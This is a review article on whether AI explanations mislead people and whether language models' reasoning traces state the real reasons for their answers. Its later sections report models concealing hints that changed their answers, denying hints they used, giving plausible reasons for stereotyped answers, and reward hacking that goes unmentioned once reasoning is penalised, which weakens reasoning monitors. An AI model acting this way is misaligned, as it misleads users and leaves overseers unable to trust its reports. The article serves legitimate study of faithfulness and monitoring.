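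Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, call empty reasons "placebic" and tested them in a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. None of the ten participants who got no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who got a placebic explanation and four of the ten who got a real one. Both explanation groups also gave higher ratings on nearly all the questions about trust.

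With ten people in each group, this is only suggestive. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between no explanation and a placebic one. The placebic explanation also had some content. It promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise is relevant to someone choosing a meal, and participants without explanations do not seem to have seen it. All four who chose the salad after a placebic explanation said that they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. The researchers could have tested this by showing another group the promise without the reason.

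Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a placebic (empty) explanation as a control. If a real explanation persuades people no more than an empty one, its content cannot be what persuades them. None of the experiments on misleading explanations described above had such a group, but Danry and colleagues made a similar comparison. They classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. An invented example is "this headline is true because scientists have studied the subject".

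For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower after logically invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). On average, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict had increased its effect by about the same amount, so an invalid explanation may have been no better than none. For true headlines, invalid explanations were not significantly less effective than valid ones. The photocopier result therefore does not apply to every AI explanation. Letting someone make a few copies is a small favor, whereas these participants were trying to decide what was true and had some reason to read the argument.

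Technical training does not necessarily protect people from weak explanations. All of Eiband's participants had a background in IT. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. Both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons, and both found value in explanations beyond what the designers had intended. In the diet experiment, the four participants who chose the salad after a real explanation cited the app's high certainty, but the app was a mock-up and had not calculated any certainty.

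### People who kept their own answers

In a study with 80 participants, made-up explanations did not lead more people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, using the lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The researchers scripted the predictions so that half were wrong.

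Half of the participants saw what the researchers call bogus explanations alongside the AI's predictions. ChatGPT wrote these around a random line from the lyrics. One explanation claimed that a line about it seeming too late suggested determination and would appeal to a wide audience. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions.

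The researchers found no statistical difference between the groups, which both switched in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that bogus explanations put people off, and no sign that they made the AI more persuasive. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions, with 70% of answers correct compared with 63%, and had taken longer to answer, so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

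They kept them, but not because they saw through the explanations. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations noticed this, and most found the explanations plausible. One noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Five found the explanations plausible but thought the AI had too little information to predict accurately, so people can accept an explanation and still doubt the prediction.

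Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople to choose where to send a patrol. Participants read notes about the area and made a choice, then saw an AI's choice and decided again. The AI gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. The researchers set the AI to be right in four of the eight rounds.

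The study tested whether ordinary explanations, not ones designed to mislead, help people distinguish good advice from bad. No type of explanation made laypeople significantly better at this than having none. They found visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but did not report significantly more trust. Officers who saw the combined version reported more trust than the other officers, averaging 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but their decisions were no better. With only 12 officers divided among four versions, one or two unusually trusting people could have produced the difference in trust.

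The officers generally trusted predictive policing before the experiment, rating their trust at 7.2 out of 10 on average, although the paper's title suggests that they distrusted the system too much for explanations to help. One officer, who gave a rating of 2, wrote that using AI for this purpose was fundamentally wrong. That officer was in the group without explanations, so it is unknown whether an explanation would have helped. Two other sceptics saw explanations and still objected that AI lacks human intuition or an understanding of how offenders think. This is weak evidence, from only two people, that explanations do not always overcome distrust.

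### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that some answers are easier to check than others, but this does not fully explain who resists. Participants could have checked the film review labels by reading the reviews on the screen, yet they agreed with the reversed labels almost as often as with the originals. In the Eurovision study, participants could not tell from the lyrics and clips where a song had finished, and they still rarely followed the AI. Part of the reason may be that people do not make the effort to check. In the policing study, 12 laypeople said they simply accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow. None of these experiments tested the effect of checking directly by giving the same explanations to people with and without a way to check.

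People's confidence in their own judgement may matter more. In the Eurovision study, those who spent longer on their initial answers tended to switch more often (a correlation of 0.34), perhaps because they were less sure. Half the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. Spillner and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer first makes people more attached to it. However, participants in the headline experiment also gave a rating before seeing the AI's verdict, and many changed it.

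Some of this difference could come from how the researchers recorded answers. Suppose an explanation lowers a participant's confidence that a song won from 80% to 60%. She still answers "winner", so the Eurovision study records no change. The same loss of confidence would have lowered her rating on the slider in the headline experiment. The Eurovision explanations may therefore have influenced people in ways the researchers couldn't detect.

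There is stronger evidence that explanations are more persuasive when they match people's criteria, because Yang and colleagues varied the match directly. A poor match might also help explain the Eurovision result, since few people would predict a winner from a random line of lyrics. But most participants who commented found those explanations plausible, so a poor match cannot be the only reason. Matching also did not increase agreement about reoffending, perhaps because people are more cautious when a mistake could harm someone.

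Finally, stated trust and actual decisions often changed independently:

| Experiment | Explanations compared | Decisions | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | Adjusted to bias decisions, or ordinary | Less fair | No significant difference |
| Yang and colleagues, reoffending task | Matched to the user's criteria, or to the AI's | No significant change in agreement | Higher |
| Spillner and colleagues | Bogus, or none | No significant difference in switching | Slightly higher |
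| Mehrotra and colleagues, retired officers | Text with visuals, or other versions | No better | Higher |

Only 31 people gave trust ratings in the Eurovision study, and there were few officers, so those two differences are uncertain. The other two experiments show the problem with relying on either measure alone. Li and Yin would have missed the unfair decisions if they had only used questionnaires. Yang and colleagues also found an increase in trust that they would have missed by only counting agreement in the reoffending task, and this increase might affect how closely people check the AI's later advice. The bail study measured only stated trust, so its result applies more directly to people who approve a system than to those who must decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case.

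## Do language models state the real reasons for their answers?

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately wrote or adjusted the misleading explanations. A language model can also give false reasons for its own answer without being asked to. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer, but the order of the text doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the answer.

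### Why reasoning can come first and still be post-hoc

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each through a calculation over the question and everything it has written so far. The reasoning trace contains the results of these calculations but not the calculations themselves. Suppose a bank's language model tends to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. The postcode is part of the input, so it can bias the whole trace towards refusal even if the trace discusses only income and savings.

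*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) formally describes how a model's answer and explanation are produced. The answer depends on the prompt and on hidden factors, such as tendencies the model acquired in training. The explanation depends on the prompt, the answer and hidden factors, so it need not name whatever decided the answer.

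They also distinguish whether an explanation reflects how the model decided from whether the answer depended on the written explanation. The bank's model might need to write down the ratio of repayments to income, because it uses that figure later, and then apply a stricter limit because of the postcode. Deleting the ratio would change the decision, so the decision depended on the trace, but the trace doesn't mention the postcode. Even a trace that the answer depends on is therefore a post-hoc explanation, because nobody obtained it by inspecting the model's workings.

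### The cue test

Since researchers don't know a model's real reasons, they supply one themselves and check whether the model reports it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) follows the usual procedure. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, Young counts the answer as influenced by the cue. Young excludes all other cases. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning trace and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. The score is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge it.

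Only the cue differs between the two runs, so a switch to C is good but not conclusive evidence that the cue mattered. Almost any extra sentence can change the answer of a model that was close to undecided, and the new answer may be C by chance. A third run with an irrelevant sentence would show how often this happens.

The cue can be a detail in the prompt rather than a suggested answer. Cheah and colleagues imagine asking a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the story says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it may instead answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

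### Acceptable reasons for a stereotyped answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test for language models' written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old models, on 13 sets of reasoning problems. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often switched to the answer the cue favoured and argued for it, without mentioning the cue in their explanations. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

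The same paper tested social stereotypes. Suppose a story describes a Black man and a white man beside a car, and one of them knocks on the window. The model is asked which man was trying to buy drugs, but the story doesn't contain enough information to tell. The researchers wrote two versions of each story, switching which person the suggestive detail described. A model that relied on the knock would change its answer when the other man knocked, but the models often gave answers that followed the stereotype. For example, a model might cite the knock as suspicious when the Black man did it, but say there wasn't enough information when the white man did.

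Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, since it refers to what someone did and not to race. The bail explanation that persuaded most of the law students had the same structure, but Lakkaraju and Bastani had to search for it, whereas these models produced theirs without being told to mislead. Even a careful reader could not have detected the problem from only one version of the story.

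### How often reasoning models mention a cue

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the answers the cue had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

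Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and similar cues. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The model acknowledged the cue in its trace in 69.7% of these cases, according to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Model size hardly predicted the acknowledgment rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

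DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. The increase is not evidence that the model had become more faithful, because Young's cues were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

Young's own study also got different rates from different judging methods. A second method searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the traces without them to a panel of models. Its overall acknowledgment rate was 82.6%. For the professor cue, the rate was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The professor cue had the highest rate of all under the second method, but Claude's rate for it was lower than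 its rate for a cue from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

People who use these models may see only the final answer, which mentions the cue much less often than the trace does. Young searched both for keywords:

| Model | Trace acknowledges the cue (Claude's judgement) | Keyword in trace | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
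| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young suggests that models recognise the cue and systematically suppress it in their answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines this divergence between trace and answer. A simpler possibility is that the final answer is a summary that omits most of the trace. Either way, a user who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's answer would not learn that a cue had changed it.

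Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps or harms its answer. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, users are least likely to learn of a hint when it has led the model to the right answer, and will credit the model with working it out.

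### Less obvious cues and newer models

A professor's opinion or a leaked answer key is an obvious cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use, in which a model learns a user's views and adjusts its answer to suit them. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as when an assistant looks something up.

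The researchers checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer; mentioning the user's views was not enough. All 15 models, including five with at least 284 billion parameters, stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also less often when the preference came from a tool output rather than a user message. The drop for tool outputs ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

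A low rate of stating the decision to follow the preference matters less if the model rarely follows it. Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all cued answers that followed the preference without stating that decision. If 50% of answers follow the preference and 40% of those include the statement, the share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%. Every model also did worse on this measure with tool outputs, with a share 3 to 21 percentage points higher.

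Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common when the cue was in the user's message. Another AI model tried to identify tailored answers. Giving it the trace as well as the answer improved its detection score by at most 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the cue came through a tool, the trace made no detectable difference.

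Most of the evidence on the leading closed models comes from the companies that make them. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what these companies had disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's tests consistently found some unfaithful reasoning in its Claude models, although the more powerful ones did better. Google's safety reports do not systematically include faithfulness tests. Because the companies define and measure faithfulness differently, their results can't be ranked against each other or against Chen's 25% and 39%.

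### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

If a trace shows that a model has engaged in reward hacking, an obvious response is to penalise it. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results.

In its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google used an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

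As a rough calculation, suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts in a given number of tasks, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts increased by 26%, in line with the associated features, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Openly mentioned shortcuts would fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by how often hacking terms appeared in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

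Google did not use this small run for any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two runs can differ for other reasons.

Scoring can train a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning trace. Suppose a correct result earns one point, an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and a shortcut always succeeds. The honest attempt then earns 0.6 on average. If the scorer deducts half a point whenever the trace mentions a shortcut, a shortcut that is mentioned earns 0.5 and one that isn't earns 1. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so it favours the unmentioned shortcut over the honest attempt. This doesn't require a plan to deceive, because some traces will leave out the shortcut by chance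 and training reinforces those. The penalty would favour honest work only if the scorer could also detect shortcuts from the solution.

Traces can also omit shortcuts when nobody penalises them. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models used hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, according to Young. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Some researchers train models to mention what influenced them rather than penalising unwelcome reasons.

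### What the cue test misses

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false, and tests this by generating many reasoning traces for the same question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it. For two other models the chance stayed below 50%, and with some other cues extra traces hardly raised it.

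So gemma-3-4b-it could often produce an explanation that mentioned the professor. But if each trace had the same independent chance of mentioning the professor, a chance of about 13% per trace would be enough to give a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 traces. A user normally sees one trace, and knowing that another might have mentioned the cue would not make her better informed.

A cue may also influence the answer gradually, so the trace has no single moment of influence to report. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up through the reasoning. For example, a model might check the hinted option a little less strictly at each step. Every sentence in the trace could then fairly describe its step, even though the model would have reached a different conclusion without the hint. The paper investigates this by restarting the reasoning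 from different points and comparing the resulting answers.

When a model denies using a hint that it used, its explanation is hard to excuse as merely incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question but used them anyway. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to be more faithful, gives another example that is hard to excuse. Several models changed their answer to a number-sequence problem from the correct 1 to a hinted 0. Conventionally trained models often gave plausible reasoning for hinted answers like this one without acknowledging the hint's influence.

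Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it was decisive, either. The usual score counts only cases where the cue changed the answer, so a model that mentions every cue gets full marks. Cheah and colleagues instead use the correlation between influence and mention across all cases. Suppose a cue changes a model's answer to 30 questions out of 100:

| | Mentions when the cue changed the answer | Mentions when it didn't | Usual score | Correlation |
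|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 100% | 0 |
| Model B | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 80% | 0.69 |

Model A has the better score, but a reader can't tell from its mentions whether the cue mattered. Model B is eight times as likely to mention the cue when it changed the answer as when it didn't.

The test also covers only influences that researchers think to plant. Nobody knows in advance which stereotypes or chance associations will affect an ordinary answer, and a model that reports a conspicuous hint may not report them. Some models also noticed that the situation was artificial. In the study by Gema and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 showed signs of suspecting a test in 14.1% of cases where the user's message stated the preference plainly. The researchers excluded such cases from their main results, but a model may suspect a test without saying so in its trace.

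A trace can also mislead even without a hidden cue. Davies and Bearman describe models that need the extra calculation they do while writing a trace, although the words do not reflect it. Researchers can look for this by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes as expected. A model might also encode information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from all these kinds of test for each major model, but none of the leading companies does so yet.

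## Do language models' explanations make people accept wrong answers?

A language model's explanation may help a user decide whether an answer is right, even if it leaves out what influenced the answer. For example, a valid proof supports its conclusion no matter how the model reached it. The risk is that models can argue just as fluently for wrong answers.

Researchers test whether explanations mislead people by comparing how often people accept correct and wrong answers, with and without explanations. An explanation that raises both rates equally only makes people more willing to agree. If it widens the gap between the two rates, it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

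### Exam problems that participants could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and the researchers chose the problems so that four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 payment.

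The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, one-sided explanations or two-sided explanations. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations, which argued that R1's answer was correct even when it was wrong, and the two-sided explanations, which argued both that the answer might be correct and that it might not.

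| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Participants who saw only the answer did little better than chance, with 53.1% of their judgements correct. Participants accepted correct answers more often with each of the four kinds of explanation. They accepted wrong answers more often only with the one-sided explanation, and the increase was only 3.8 percentage points.

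### What counts as false trust

The last column of the table is the paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The answer-only percentages correspond to 58 correct and 52 wrong answers accepted, which gives 52 / (58 + 52), or 47.3%. By this measure, false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it. In a footnote, they attribute the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

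The claim is partly right if it refers to the number of wrong answers people accepted. People who saw one-sided explanations accepted slightly more wrong answers, but they also accepted many more correct ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. Neither figure is enough by itself, because someone who accepts one correct answer and rejects the other seven answers has no false trust but has misjudged three correct answers.

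The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare each group only with the two-sided group, and none concerns the false-trust measure, so they do not settle the question. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). The answer-only group also made significantly fewer correct judgements than the two-sided group (p = 0.032). In the appendix's simpler comparisons of the same groups, both 95% intervals are compatible with no difference.

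No test compares one-sided explanations or reasoning traces with the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that one-sided explanations could have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a 10-point decrease to an 18-point increase. For correct answers, the same calculation gives p-values of about 0.04 for one-sided explanations and 0.03 for traces. These p-values are somewhat too low because each person judged several answers. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that explanations increased acceptance of correct answers than that they increased acceptance of wrong ones.

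### How much the two-sided explanation helped

Participants who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, but those who saw reasoning traces judged answers correctly just as often (60.5%, compared with 60.4%). The participants with traces accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and these differences cancelled out because half the answers were wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those with traces would have judged 72% of answers correctly and those with two-sided explanations 66%.

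The case against an answer can also fail to identify a real mistake. One problem asked for an integral, and R1 answered correctly. DeepSeek V3's argument against the answer listed errors that someone might make, such as treating an even function as odd, without showing that R1 had made any of them. Doubts like these could apply to almost any answer. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered the acceptance of correct answers by 6 points and of wrong answers by 11, so they may have helped people tell the two apart as well as making them more doubtful in general. But the difference between those drops is too small to be sure.

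An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also tested explanations that included arguments for both sides. People who saw either these explanations or ordinary ones were less confident than people who saw retrieved text, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

The benefit may also depend on what the reader knows. Before seeing each answer, the exam participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. When they thought they might find it, 64.0% of their judgements were correct with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. But when they said they knew the solution, 61.5% were correct with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. Arguments against a correct answer may make people doubt it even when they had good reason to accept it, although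 these subgroups are small and the paper did not test the differences.

### Explanations that seem to reveal how the model worked

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of reasoning traces. The reasoning traces came from R1 itself, but DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing any of R1's work, so it could not have reported how R1 reached an answer.

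Some participants may have thought the question was whether the text helped them understand the problem, which a tidy 250-word solution does better than a long trace full of repeated checks. Others may have believed they were reading R1's method. This belief seems common. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine of them treated its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had worked. Some inferred this from the step-by-step format and others from the citations. Three people with technical knowledge of language models firmly rejected the idea.

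People in the exam study accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful, and 35.6% of those whose traces they called unhelpful. Their judgements were correct for 55.8% of the answers with helpful traces and 66.7% of those with unhelpful ones. Participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they had accepted the answer, and the figures don't prove that helpful traces misled them. However, most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a trace that makes no sense to the reader may be a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

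### A larger experiment with sources

Kim and colleagues also found stronger evidence that explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers, in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", which they were told was a new AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to three sources, in every combination. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanations therefore gave reasons for the answer rather than an account of how Theta had reached it.

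| What Theta showed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised the acceptance of correct answers from about 70% to 79%, and of wrong answers from about 73% to 80%. The researchers found no significant difference between the two effects. Participants therefore accepted more wrong answers in total when they saw explanations. The false-trust measure would still make the explanations look slightly beneficial, because without sources, wrong answers made up 53.8% of the accepted answers when there was no explanation and 51.4% when there was one. The total matters more to someone who bears the consequences of each mistake.

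Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. Among those who saw a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question when it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% when it gave one. Their average confidence in their final answer was 4.92 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 5.47 with one.

Sources, by contrast, lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 6. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the answer was wrong, those who opened a source still accepted it most of the time, but they ended up with the correct answer in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't open one. Careful people may have been more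 likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots provide. When Theta was wrong, they also increased people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Broken or irrelevant links might have reassured people without giving them a way to find the mistake.

### Contradictions that readers can see

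Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. The one about South America included the claim that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

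Readers can also compare an explanation with separate evidence. In a user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some participants wrote that mismatches between the two helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Participants reported using explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). This suggests they could sometimes tell useful explanations from misleading ones, but the gap is small.

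In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and planted errors in the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

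Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A missing step is hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong, and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to state. Participants who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, about the same as those who read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who reported an error averaged 1.99.

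Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common error in explanations from six AI models. But they used an AI judge to identify errors, and many of the errors it counted may not have been real. The judge flagged 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations and, with the same instructions, 20% of explanations that people had checked and found sound.

### Length and confident wording

An explanation can influence readers through its style as well as its argument. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o (all now old models) to exam or trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots do not normally show.

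They then measured how well each set of estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

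People also overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates for GPT-3.5 were off by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The researchers had chosen an unusually large share of questions that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly, so people who expected its usual performance would have been too optimistic. But the explanations did not make the lower accuracy apparent to them.

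In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and wording. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Adding a short explanation raised people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct, and a long one raised them further. Yet people separated correct answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with no reasons at all (0.57). This is the clearest evidence in these studies that explanations can persuade people without helping them judge whether an answer is correct.

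The model's stated confidence also strongly affected people's estimates, which were lower when it wrote that it was not sure and higher when it wrote that it was sure. To see whether accurate statements of confidence could help, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. In these cases, people were better at recognising likely mistakes, but they did not answer the exam questions more accurately themselves, apparently because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

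In the moral scenarios, participants reported fewer errors when explanations were worded confidently, but their average agreement and trust hardly changed. They reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "perhaps", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely". All three percentages are well below the 58% average for flawed explanations, so they seem to include sound ones, and confident wording may partly have reduced false alarms. Tone may affect trust less in moral questions because most people have their own views on them, whereas few of Steyvers's participants could check an answer in high-school physics.

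### Persuasion or confirmation bias?

When people accept a wrong answer after reading an explanation, the explanation may have taught them something false or strengthened what they already believed. Researchers can't tell which without knowing what people thought beforehand, and Park and colleagues did not ask. They found that participants who agreed more with a verdict also trusted the system more (r = 0.82) and were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (r = −0.29). Agreement might make people read less critically, but finding an error could also lead them to disagree. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that agreement reduces attention.

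The same study gives a better indication, because the researchers also varied the verdict. Some participants saw the verdict from an existing set of moral judgements, and others saw the opposite. Among those who read sound reasoning, agreement with the standard verdict averaged 5.86 out of 7, and agreement with the opposite one averaged 2.54.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, standard verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict |
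|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

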